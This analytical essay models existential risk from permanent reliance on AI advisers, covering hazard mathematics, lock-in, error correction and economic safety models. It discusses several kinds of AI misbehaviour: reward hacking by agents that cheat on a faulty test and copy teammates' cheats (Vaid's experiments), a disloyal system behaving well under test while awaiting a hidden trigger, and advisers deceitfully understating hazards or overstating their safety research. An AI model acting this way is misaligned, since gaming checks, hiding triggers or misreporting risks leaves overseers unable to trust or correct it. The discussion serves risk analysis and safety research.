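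A temporary reduction in risk is worth more during a high-risk period than after it. In an example by Muñoz Morán, the risk is 0.22% a year for the first hundred years, or about 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that, or about 1% per century. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the next five years is worth about 28.6 years of life in a world like ours. Halving it for five years in the later, safer period would be worth about 1.6 years.

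### Whether to wait for safer advisers

If the adviser hazard lasts forever, lowering it before adoption can justify a long and dangerous delay. Suppose again that adoption now carries a 10% launch risk and leads to a hazard of 1%, for a value of 89v. Waiting a century means another hundred years at 20% risk, but the advisers that people then adopt have a hazard of 0.5%. The launch risk is still 10%. The value of waiting is

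0.8 × (v + 0.9 × 199v) ≈ 144v.

Waiting is better even though there is a one in five chance that nobody will be left to adopt the safer advisers. It is better as long as the century of work brings the hazard below about 0.81%.

In this example, waiting only to make the launch safer would not be worthwhile. If the delay removed the launch risk entirely but left the hazard at 1%, the expected value would be 0.8 × (v + 99v) = 80v, less than the 89v from adopting immediately. Halving a permanent hazard roughly doubles the expected value of the future, but removing a 10% launch risk makes success about 11% more likely, which is not enough to make up for a 20% risk of catastrophe while waiting.

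A short delay needs a much smaller reduction in hazard to be worthwhile. Waiting one year at the same level of danger removes about 0.22% of the chance of survival, so the delay is worthwhile if it permanently lowers the adviser hazard from 1% to just under 0.998%. Gan estimates that a laboratory could halve its models' hazard in 2.9 months if it put all its computing power into safety research. The estimate comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. If progress against the permanent adviser hazard were anywhere near as fast, a delay of months would clearly be worthwhile.

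If people learn nothing during a delay, the delay only prolongs their exposure to the hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a case where all the hazard comes from time spent developing AI and safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so each extra month increases the cumulative hazard. But the paper counts only the hazard during development, whereas knowledge that makes permanent advisers safer keeps reducing the hazard for as long as people use them.

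Standing still is also dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. The 20% risk during the wait represents this danger. If that risk were only 1%, the century of waiting in the example would be worth 178v.

Under this model, the best choice can also be to wait a very long time. If each century of waiting halved the adviser hazard without limit, waiting ten centuries would be worth about 9,900v, over a hundred times the value of adopting now, even though humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving that long. Waiting comes out ahead because the model maximizes expected value over an endless future. People who care mainly about the next few generations would reject such a long wait.

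### Which results depend on which assumptions

The claim that reducing this century's risk is worth at most v in the Simple Model depends on assuming that value per century is constant, as do the figures of 1.6v, 16v and 160v in the Time of Perils model. The decision to adopt advisers is less sensitive to this assumption. If value grows linearly with or without advisers, the break-even hazard rises only from 18.4% to 19.1%.

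The models also assign no value to anything after a catastrophe. If people survived a betrayal by their advisers with worse but still worthwhile lives, preventing it would be worth less. Thorstad does not expect the distinction between extinction and other existential catastrophes to make reducing existential risk more important.

The formula for h assumes that background disasters and adviser failures within a century are independent. If the advisers tend to fail during wars or pandemics that would have been fatal anyway, the total hazard is lower than the formula gives, though never lower than the larger of a and b. This overlap makes little difference when one risk is far larger than the other, but if both are 1%, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 2%.

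Independence between centuries means that past survival gives no information about future risk. Together, independence and a constant hazard h limit the expected future to about 1/h centuries. A hazard that falls over time, or uncertainty about its level, can remove that limit. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that ruling out a very large future requires near certainty that risk will never fall to almost zero. The break-even hazard of 18% doesn't require certainty about the far future, because at hazards that high nearly all the expected value comes from the first few dozen centuries.

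Assuming an infinite horizon matters most when the hazard is low. If humanity could last at most 10,000 centuries for physical reasons, a constant hazard of 1% would still give an expected future of 99 centuries. At a hazard of 0.01%, the limit would reduce the expected future from 9,999 centuries to about 6,300. Lowering the hazard further to 0.001% would raise it only to about 9,500 centuries, whereas without the limit it would increase about tenfold.

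A shorter horizon can change whether waiting is worthwhile. If humanity could last no more than 100 centuries, permanently halving a 1% hazard would be worth 16v instead of 100v. Waiting a century for advisers with half the hazard would be worth 56.8v, compared with 56.5v for adopting them now.

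## How fast the risk must fall for a long future to be likely

Any constant hazard above zero makes a catastrophe certain sooner or later. A hazard that falls from century to century can leave humanity some chance of surviving forever, but only if it falls fast enough. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the total hazards in successive centuries, each of them below 1. The chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum

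h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

is finite. A hazard that merely falls towards zero does not guarantee this.

### Why the total has to be finite

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any hazard h, the chance of survival 1 − h is at most e⁻ʰ. Multiplying these bounds together shows that the chance of surviving n centuries is at most

e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

As n increases, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

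If the sum is finite, the hazards after some century m add up to less than one half. For a civilization that gets through century m, the chance of a catastrophe in any later century is at most that century's hazard, so its chance of surviving forever is better than even. Its chance of getting through century m is above zero because it is a product of finitely many numbers above zero.

The proof also shows that if the hazards add up to H, the chance of surviving forever lies between 1 − H and e⁻ᴴ. If H is 10%, the chance is between 90% and 90.5%.

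The condition applies separately to the adviser hazard and to the background risk, because the total hazard in a century is never lower than either. If war and disease rapidly become less dangerous while the adviser hazard stays at 0.01% per century, the sum over all centuries is still infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the condition for continuous time, where the sum becomes the area under the hazard-rate curve. If the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t^κ, where t is time, the area is finite only if κ is greater than 1. The economist Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, had already sketched a survival curve that falls during a dangerous thousand years or so and then levels off. But he thought the future too uncertain to justify that shape, so he used a constant hazard rate in his calculations, which also made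 the mathematics easier.

### Existential security as a risk budget

In passages from *The Precipice* quoted in *What is existential security?*, Ord similarly argues that humanity needs a strict risk budget for its entire future, which successive generations have to share. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the hazards would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.46%.

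Existential security requires more than a downward trend in risk, although short definitions of the term can suggest otherwise. Ord's example works because the risk falls by a fixed fraction each century, so the hazards add up to the first hazard divided by that fraction, here 1% divided by a tenth, or 10%. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its value each century, the hazards would add up to 100% and the chance of surviving forever would be about 37%.

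The risk may also rise from time to time, as long as the total over all time stays finite. But if rises of a fixed size keep recurring, the total is infinite, however rare they become. For example, if the risk were 1% in centuries 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in all others, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving ten million centuries but no chance of surviving forever.

### Four paths

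The table compares four simple paths for the hazard. The expected lifespan is the average number of complete centuries humanity survives, if nothing else ends its history.

| Hazard in century n | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 10,000 centuries | Chance of surviving forever | Median time of catastrophe | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at first, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% | None | Infinite |
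| 1%/n | 97% | 91% | 0 | After about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries | Infinite |
| 1/(n + 1) | 9% | 0.01% | 0 | End of the 1st century | Infinite |
| 0.01% at first, doubling each century | 90% | 0 | 0 | 13th century | 11.7 centuries |

On the halving path, the hazards per century are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. Half of that risk comes in the first century and almost all of it in the first ten, so a civilization that gets through those ten centuries faces very little further risk.

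A hazard of 1%/n in century n is 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and 0.01% in the hundredth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows only about as fast as the natural logarithm of n. The chance of survival falls to one half when the hazards add up to about 0.69, which takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ centuries (more exactly, a little over half that number).

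When the hazard is 1/(n + 1), humanity faces a 50% risk in the first century, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. The chance of surviving N centuries is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The expected lifespan is the sum of these chances over all N, which is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … and therefore infinite. Humanity is as likely as not to be gone after one century, yet its average lifespan has no limit, because a tiny share of possible futures are enormously long.

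The doubling path starts with a hazard a hundred times lower than the halving path's. After ten centuries the chance of survival is 90%, and a historian looking back would see a very safe record. The hazard then reaches 10% in the 11th century, 20% in the 12th and 41% in the 13th. In the 15th century the doubling rule would take it above 100%, so nobody survives that century.

### When the median and the average disagree

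Ng distinguishes humanity's "half-life", the time it has a 50% chance of surviving, from its life expectancy. Under a constant hazard, the half-life is about 69% of the life expectancy. A hazard of 0.1% per year gives a half-life of 693 years and a life expectancy of 1,000 years. If the hazard falls over time, this relationship can disappear completely, as the 1/(n + 1) path shows.

The choice between measures can therefore decide which future looks better. A civilization on the doubling path is about ten times as likely to last ten centuries as one on the 1/(n + 1) path. Someone who maximizes the expected number of centuries over an unlimited horizon would still choose the 1/(n + 1) path, because its expected lifespan is infinite, while the doubling path's is 11.7 centuries. That preference depends on extremely unlikely futures. If we count only the first ten million centuries, or a billion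 years, the expected lifespan on the 1/(n + 1) path is 15.7 centuries, and making the horizon ten times longer adds about 2.3 more. The horizon would have to be around 10⁴³ centuries for this path to match the 99 expected centuries that a constant 1% hazard provides.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calculates that under a constant hazard of 1% per century, half of the expected lifespan comes from the first 69 centuries.

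In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of optimal safety policy, the hazard eventually falls as c/t, where c is a constant, if people have logarithmic utility. With the other parameter values from the paper's main simulation, c equals 1, which gives the same long-run decline as the 1/(n + 1) path. Humanity then has no chance of surviving forever, even though its policy is optimal by the planner's standard.

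### A finite horizon

Physics may limit how long any civilization can last. If the limit is T centuries, only the total of the hazards up to T matters. If that total is 10%, the chance of reaching the limit is at least 90%.

A constant hazard can meet this condition if it is low enough. *What is existential security?* gives the example of a yearly risk of one in 100 trillion until the last stars die, supposedly in a trillion years. The total risk is then about 1%. This hazard is one in a trillion per century, ten billion times lower than Ord's starting point of 1%.

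A slowly falling hazard can do nearly as well without starting so small. On the 1%/n path, humanity has an 85% chance of surviving a billion years and a 79% chance of surviving a trillion, although its chance of surviving forever is zero. The hazard takes a trillion years to fall to one in a trillion per century, the level at which the constant path begins. For practical purposes, the 1%/n path is likely to give humanity a long future, unlike the 1/(n + 1) path.

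### How fast a decline restores astronomical value

A reader of Thorstad's forum post asked how quickly the risk would have to fall towards zero to make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable, and whether a linear decline would be enough or it would have to be exponential. Thorstad was curious too, and invited others to work it out.

The next table shows the results for each of the four paths. It assumes two perilous centuries at 20% risk each, followed by one of the paths for at most ten million centuries, with every century worth v. The last column is the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, which was 1.6v when the risk after the perilous centuries was a constant 1% per century.

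| Hazard after the perils | Expected centuries after the perils | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, halving each century | 9.8 million | 157,000v |
| 1%/n | 8.5 million | 137,000v |
| 1/(n + 1) | 15.7 | 0.3v |
| 0.01%, doubling each century | 11.7 | 0.2v |

With no limit on the horizon, the first three values would all be infinite. Muñoz Morán's proof that the expected value is finite does not apply here, and he notes that it fails when risk decays exponentially to zero. But the infinite value on the 1/(n + 1) path is a poor guide to action if the cut is worth less than a third of a century even over a billion-year horizon.

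If the risk starts at today's level of 20%, with no sudden drop after the perils, and halves every century, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. If it falls by a tenth of its value each century, the chance is 12%. If it falls by only a hundredth each century, the chance is about seven in ten billion. All three declines are exponential, but over ten million centuries, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth about 163,000v, 30,000v and 0.1v respectively. These results depend on how fast the risk declines relative to its initial level.

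A linear decline can also work if it goes all the way to zero. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century, 19% in the second and so on, until it reaches 1% in the twentieth and then disappears. About 10% of possible futures get through all twenty centuries, and those are safe forever. The end of this decline is optimistic, since it assumes that people eliminate the last 1% of risk as easily as the first.

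A decline in risk is much less valuable if it stops short of zero. Muñoz Morán models a risk that falls exponentially towards a floor. With his default settings and a constant value per year, a small one-year cut in risk is worth only about 5% more than under constant risk. If the hazard after the perils keeps halving from 1% but never goes below 0.01%, humanity can expect roughly 9,800 centuries, a thousandth of what it could expect if the halving continued for ten million centuries.

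The hazard can be higher if later centuries are worth more. When the hazard falls roughly as c/n, the chance of surviving N centuries falls roughly as 1/Nᶜ. If each century has the same value, the expected total value is infinite only if c is at most 1. With c = 2, for example, a hazard of 2/(n + 2) gives an expected lifespan of exactly one century. If the value of century n grows as nᵏ, the expected total is infinite for c up to k + 1. On the 1/(n + 1) path, linear growth in value would raise the expected value of ten million centuries from 15.7v to almost ten million v.

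### Why the century is an arbitrary unit

The choice of period makes no difference as long as the hazards describe the same history. Sittler suggests centuries because the risk per century is large enough to think about intuitively. Muñoz Morán uses years and converts the risk so that the chance of surviving a century stays the same.

A rule such as "the hazard halves every century" is different because it specifies how fast the hazard falls. If a hazard that starts at 1% per century halves every thousand years instead, the chance of surviving forever falls from 98% to 82%. If it halves every ten thousand years, the chance is 13%. The results for a rising hazard are just as sensitive to speed. If the hazard on the doubling path doubled every decade instead of every century, the median time to catastrophe would be about 160 years.

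AI could make events move much faster. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers economic growth of 20–30% a year after transformative AI arrives, about ten times the historical rate, and predicts that slow human decisions would hold such an economy back. At 25% a year, output grows as much in 13 years as it does in a century at 3%. If the change that occurs in a century at 3% growth carries a 1% risk, a century at 25% growth carries a risk of about 7%.

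If the danger is a series of transition risks, this acceleration only brings it forward. Sittler imagines that humanity still has to discover 500 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying it. The chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%, whether the discoveries take 500 years or 50,000. The same holds for AI advisers if the danger comes mainly from installing each new generation.

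For state risks that depend on the level of technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress lowers the total risk, and that a permanent acceleration can make long-term survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard is 1%/A per century, where A is the level of technology. If A equals n in century n, the hazard is 1%/n and a catastrophe is certain eventually. If progress speeds up so that A equals n², the hazards add up to only 1.6%, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever.

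This benefit depends on safety measures keeping pace with the danger. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, in proportion to n², where n is time in centuries. The hazard starts at 1% per century. If the danger grows as √n, the hazard falls as 1%/n^1.5 and humanity has a 97% chance of surviving forever. If the danger speeds up and grows as n^1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but only as 1%/√n, and there is an even chance of catastrophe within about 1,250 centuries. An acceleration that makes AI advisers more powerful without also speeding up the work of checking them could have this effect.

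The risk from misadvice may be better measured per major decision than per century. Suppose advisers start with a 1% hazard per century, and the risk in each decision halves every century. If the number of decisions grows by half each century, the hazard per century falls by a quarter each time, and humanity has a 96% chance of surviving forever. If the number of decisions doubles each century, the hazard stays at 1%, even though each decision becomes safer. If it triples, the hazard rises by half each century.

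## Why the risk might fall toward zero

The total risk from permanent reliance on AI advisers stays finite only if the hazard keeps falling over the centuries. There are two main arguments that it could. The engineering argument is that digital systems may be able to keep the same aims indefinitely, which would make betrayal extremely rare. The economic argument is that societies buy more safety as they get richer, and may buy enough to drive existential risk towards zero.

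### Storing aims without loss

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue on engineering grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper also explains how a system like the AI police Shulman imagined, which would enforce a treaty for billions of years, might stay loyal for that long. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

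The argument starts from the claim that people could record complicated aims exactly. Written rules are too short for this. For example, nobody can now find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. But a digital mind could study an institution's aims, discuss difficult cases with its founders and then go into storage. It could be restarted a million years later to judge cases the founders never considered.

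Stored data decay, but copies protect against this efficiently. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between inspections, independently of the others. At each inspection, the institution takes the majority value and repairs any copy that disagrees. The chance that the majority is wrong is 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five and about one in 2.3 billion with eleven. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the storage space grows only in proportion to it. According to the noisy-channel theorem, more efficient codes can make the chance of error in a sufficiently long message arbitrarily small using a fixed multiple of the original storage space.

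Computation needs similar protection, because small errors can accumulate over many steps. The institution can break a computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware and pass on the most common result. If the computation takes w operations, the number of times each part is repeated has to grow only in proportion to log w, so the total number of operations grows as w log w. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion roughly doubles the repetitions needed for each part.

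Keeping copies in many places guards against fires and earthquakes, which leaves worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks as the remaining threats. To rule out attacks, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Advisers that serve one of several competing countries would not have this protection.

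### Keeping aims fixed while the advisers learn

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but its aims can still change, because an AI adviser has to learn about the world and what it learns may alter what it pursues. If AGI kept its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, storing those goals exactly would solve the problem. But human values seem to be a mixture of many habits and intuitions, and *AGI and Lock-in* allows that AGI's values might be too.

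The paper's main remedy is to reset AI advisers often. After a routine task, the institution returns the adviser to a thoroughly tested state. For a novel or especially important decision, it restarts the original version, which has had no chance to drift, and gives it only the information it needs to judge the case.

Some work takes too long for frequent resets. A researcher may need years of experience with a problem, so copies with less exposure to it would supervise the work and approve each new design. They might not understand every step, but they could block anything clearly dangerous.

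The institution can also poll several copies of the original adviser, giving each a different summary of the situation with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagree, their judgment may depend on something that should not matter. When they cannot settle a disagreement, the institution can choose a safe option, even if it is not the best one.

An institution doesn't need all of these methods from the start. It could invest enough to stay stable for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to stay stable for a few centuries, and so on. Suppose the first stage lasts a century, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage has a 1% chance of failure. The institution then has a 79% chance of completing 24 stages, which together last about 1.7 billion years. Its chance of lasting forever is still zero, because each new stage adds another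 1% risk. The total risk is finite only if later stages become safer as well as longer.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in their claims about storage and about defence against outside disruption. They are less certain that people can build aligned systems and keep them aligned, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they have not identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

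They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could last that long without further technological progress. Over trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think a stable society could more likely than not last a trillion years, and they put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or more. The chance that people build such a society is lower, since they might not try or might fail.

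### Loyal advisers can still be wrong

An adviser can keep its original aims and still not know about new dangers. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a system as aligned if it is competent and its failures are accidents rather than attempts to undermine the institution, so an aligned adviser can still give misadvice. Frequent resets may make misadvice more likely, since an adviser reset to its tested state every week cannot accumulate ten years' experience of a new technology.

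The institution could reduce this problem by briefing the restarted copy on everything relevant and choosing the safe option when in doubt, but only if someone knows what is relevant and which option is safe. A fresh copy of Kennedy's best adviser, given a perfect summary of what the American government knew, would still not have known about the tactical warheads in Cuba.

More drastically, an institution that feared unfamiliar dilemmas could halt technological progress to prevent new ones from arising. This would remove one source of misadvice, but the risks of existing technology would remain, and people might be unable to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

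A stable AI institution could also outlast humanity, so its expected lifespan is not an estimate of humanity's. Among the paper's reasons for expecting AI institutions to last are that biological pandemics cannot infect them and that they could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Neither reason applies directly to people. An institution whose goal is to protect humans would try to save them, but it could fail and continue to run without them.

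Error correction does much more to prevent betrayal than to prevent misadvice. If the adviser hazard were 1% per century, half of it from betrayal and half from misadvice, eliminating betrayal would double the expected length of the future to about 200 centuries. Eliminating misadvice as well would require better knowledge of the world.

### Preserving the mistakes of the founders

Perfect stability through exact copying stops the risk of betrayal from growing, but it also preserves any mistake in the original aims and prevents later correction.

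Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution can be stable against everything except the kinds of change it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could also keep its aims open to revision for several centuries and fix them only gradually. Suppose the aims have a 20% chance of being bad at the start. In each century, people have a 30% chance of noticing and correcting bad aims, while good aims have a 0.5% chance of turning bad. After ten centuries, the chance that the aims are bad is only about 2%. But this calculation assumes that bad aims do no permanent harm before people correct them.

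Bad aims might also be hard to notice. A disloyal system could behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having supervisors examine the system's internal computations as well as its behaviour. According to the paper, an institution would more likely than not be able to achieve highly transparent systems eventually, if it selected them for transparency and accepted large sacrifices.

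The paper also makes alignment easier by assuming that AI of roughly human ability is enough. A dominant institution could ban stronger systems and study the ones it had for as long as it liked. This assumption is reasonable for an argument about keeping an institution stable, but less helpful to anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils by giving much better advice than human experts can, because supervisors may be unable to judge advice from systems far more capable than they are.

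### When copies fail together

Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for larger events, such as a meteor that damages all of a computer's bits at once. A persuasive but false argument could affect copies of an adviser in the same way. Suppose each of eleven copies has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake, and one decision in a thousand involves a flaw that all of them share. Independent mistakes would make the majority wrong only once in 2.3 billion decisions, but the shared flaw would make it wrong once in a thousand, however many copies were added.

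AI agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test.

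Only 7% of agents that worked alone broke this rule. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of these, 94% cheated when the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. A majority of eleven agents would cheat in about one case in 25,000 if each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, and almost every time if each had a 94% chance.

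Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better in some conditions. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

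A polling system could avoid this kind of contagion by keeping the copies apart until they vote. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends independent judgments to remove random drift, but it also suggests letting copies discuss difficult decisions. Vaid's results are a reason to hold the vote before the discussion.

The experiments also give some support to resets. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

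A panel of different models might be safer than a panel of copies of one model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat. But the ranking may vary with the task. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

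All of these tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researchers planted the first cheat. The results show that a low error rate for agents working alone can be a poor guide to the error rate of a group, but they do not give a probability that advisers would jointly recommend something catastrophic. Isolating the copies from one another would not remove the mistakes they share from having the same training.

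### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that technological development can lower risk in two ways, neither of which depends on perfect copies or loyal institutions. It brings technical solutions sooner, and it makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. The second effect could produce an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which risk first rises with economic development and then falls. It is named after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar pattern some economists have proposed for pollution.

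The December 2024 version sets out a model of this process. The hazard rate is

h = d × A^α × x^β,

where d is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is a policy choice between 0 and 1. Technology determines how much society could consume, and x is the share that it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The exponent α measures how quickly technology increases the danger, and β measures how strongly the danger responds to safety policy.

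If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and kept its consumption unchanged would halve the share it consumed, so its hazard would fall by half.

Wealth makes this sacrifice more attractive for two reasons. Richer people lose less well-being when they give up a given share of their consumption, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. In the model, a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5 and everyone's consumption doubles, people lose about 29% less well-being by giving up 1% of it.

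In the model, the best policy for a poor society is to consume everything and let the hazard rise, because safety is not yet worth any sacrifice. Once society is rich enough, the best policy is to give up some consumption for safety, balancing the well-being lost against the benefit of lower risk. If γ is 1.5, the hazard under this policy eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the total risk stays finite under this policy only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. Their simulation uses γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomic research.

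Safety policy also has to be effective enough, which in the model means β must exceed α. Otherwise society can keep the hazard from rising only by reducing consumption towards zero. If the hazard also depends on how fast technology changes, as it might if each new generation of advisers brought new dangers, policy has to outweigh that effect as well.

Technology must also keep improving. The main model assumes it grows exponentially. If it grew only as a power of time, total risk in the simulation would be finite only if the exponent were greater than five. But fast development can also create dangers. In the December 2025 version, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This can limit the safest growth rate.

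The simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year and a planner who also discounts the future at 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today. It rises until around 2049 and then declines, eventually halving about every 173 years. The chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65%, and this result does not require the planner to be a longtermist.

The sacrifice is very large, though. A century after the hazard starts to fall, society consumes less than a third of what it could, and after two centuries less than a tenth. People still become richer, because technology improves faster than the share they consume declines.

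### What the newer model answers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark in conference slides from January 2025 that the time of perils hypothesis has received surprisingly little defense, given its importance. Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for it, but he objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. In that model, one sector of the economy produces consumption goods, which raise risk, and another produces safety, which lowers it.

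Thorstad's main objection, as *Summary* explains, is that the most worrying risks, such as those from AI or engineered pathogens, come from advances in technology rather than from consumption. People could consume less without making those technologies any safer. Thorstad also sees no reason to expect the original results to hold if technology simply replaced consumption in the 2020 equations, because technology helps produce both consumption goods and safety.

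The newer model largely resolves this objection. In it, technology raises the hazard directly, even if safety policy stays the same, and the best policy can still lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

But the model assumes, rather than shows, that safety policy can control every dangerous technology. It sets β greater than α because survival would otherwise be impossible. If α were 1 and β only 0.5, doubling technology would double the danger, while halving the share consumed would reduce it by only 29%. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner had similarly acknowledged that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

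This assumption is harder to defend for permanent AI advisers. The policies that x represents include banning a dangerous product to lower its risk, but people who depend permanently on AI advice cannot ban their advisers without losing advice they need to survive. Although they can still pay for better testing or slower deployment, they have lost the most reliable way of controlling a dangerous technology.

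### Who decides how much to spend

In the model, a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. In a comment quoted on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman criticizes the earlier version for treating safety policy as if the world decided collectively how much danger to accept in return for consumption. Real countries and companies compete, and each may gain from taking a risk that everyone shares.

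Firms competing over AI can make very different choices from those a planner would make. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to develop AGI. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value, so a larger market does not automatically lead to more caution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their results. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential risk even if they discount the future at a conventional rate. They reply that policy doesn't have to be perfect now. Growth can still help if governments eventually weigh safety against consumption correctly, and a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit.

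Even self-interested people have reason to spend a lot when the risk is high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, removing an adviser hazard of 1% per century would be worth about $1,000 per person each year. Once the hazard had fallen to 0.01% per century, removing the rest would be worth only about $10 per person each year. Much greater wealth would raise these amounts, but people would have to keep paying to prevent a danger that hardly anyone expected to see.

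### Safety work that relies on the advisers

A civilization that depends on AI advisers would probably also use them to study and monitor adviser safety, which could greatly reduce the effort safety work requires. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system, though Gan considers cases in which that knowledge loses value as technology changes. Gan also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. AI can also catch misconduct that it can recognize, as when the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 cheats.

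But people may have no independent way to tell how much the advisers' safety research has reduced the hazard. Reducing the adviser hazard from 1% to 0.01% per century requires halving it between six and seven times. If the advisers overstate the productivity of their safety research by a factor of two, the same work achieves only half as many halvings, and people would believe the hazard was 0.01% when it was 0.1%.

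Understating the current danger also leads people to spend too little on safety. If advisers tell the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation that the hazard is only a tenth of its true level, whether through error or deceit, society starts paying for safety about 70 years later than it would have with accurate reports. Its chance of surviving forever drops from 65% to roughly 13%. The hazard still falls at the same rate in the long run, so the total risk remains finite.

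If reports understate the hazard by a factor that grows over time, the error can prevent the true hazard from falling at all. With the same parameter values, this happens if the ratio of the true hazard to the reported one doubles about every 140 years. Richer people would still be willing to pay more for safety, but they would believe, based on the reports, that they needed less of it.

Research that relies on the advisers may also be unable to find some of their flaws. Suppose the adviser hazard is 1% per century, and one hundredth of it comes from a flaw that the advisers cannot detect or will not report. Spending could eliminate the rest of the hazard, but a constant 0.01% per century would remain, so the total hazard over an unlimited future would still be infinite.

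People could reduce the risk by paying for checks that do not rely on the same AI advisers. They could train human experts to work without AI, keep simple tools that people can verify, or compare systems that different developers trained in different ways. These checks take money and time that could go to consumption, and they sometimes cause people to delay or reject good advice. If the AI advice is that the danger is small, people will see little reason to pay for the checks.

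## Why the risk might persist or grow

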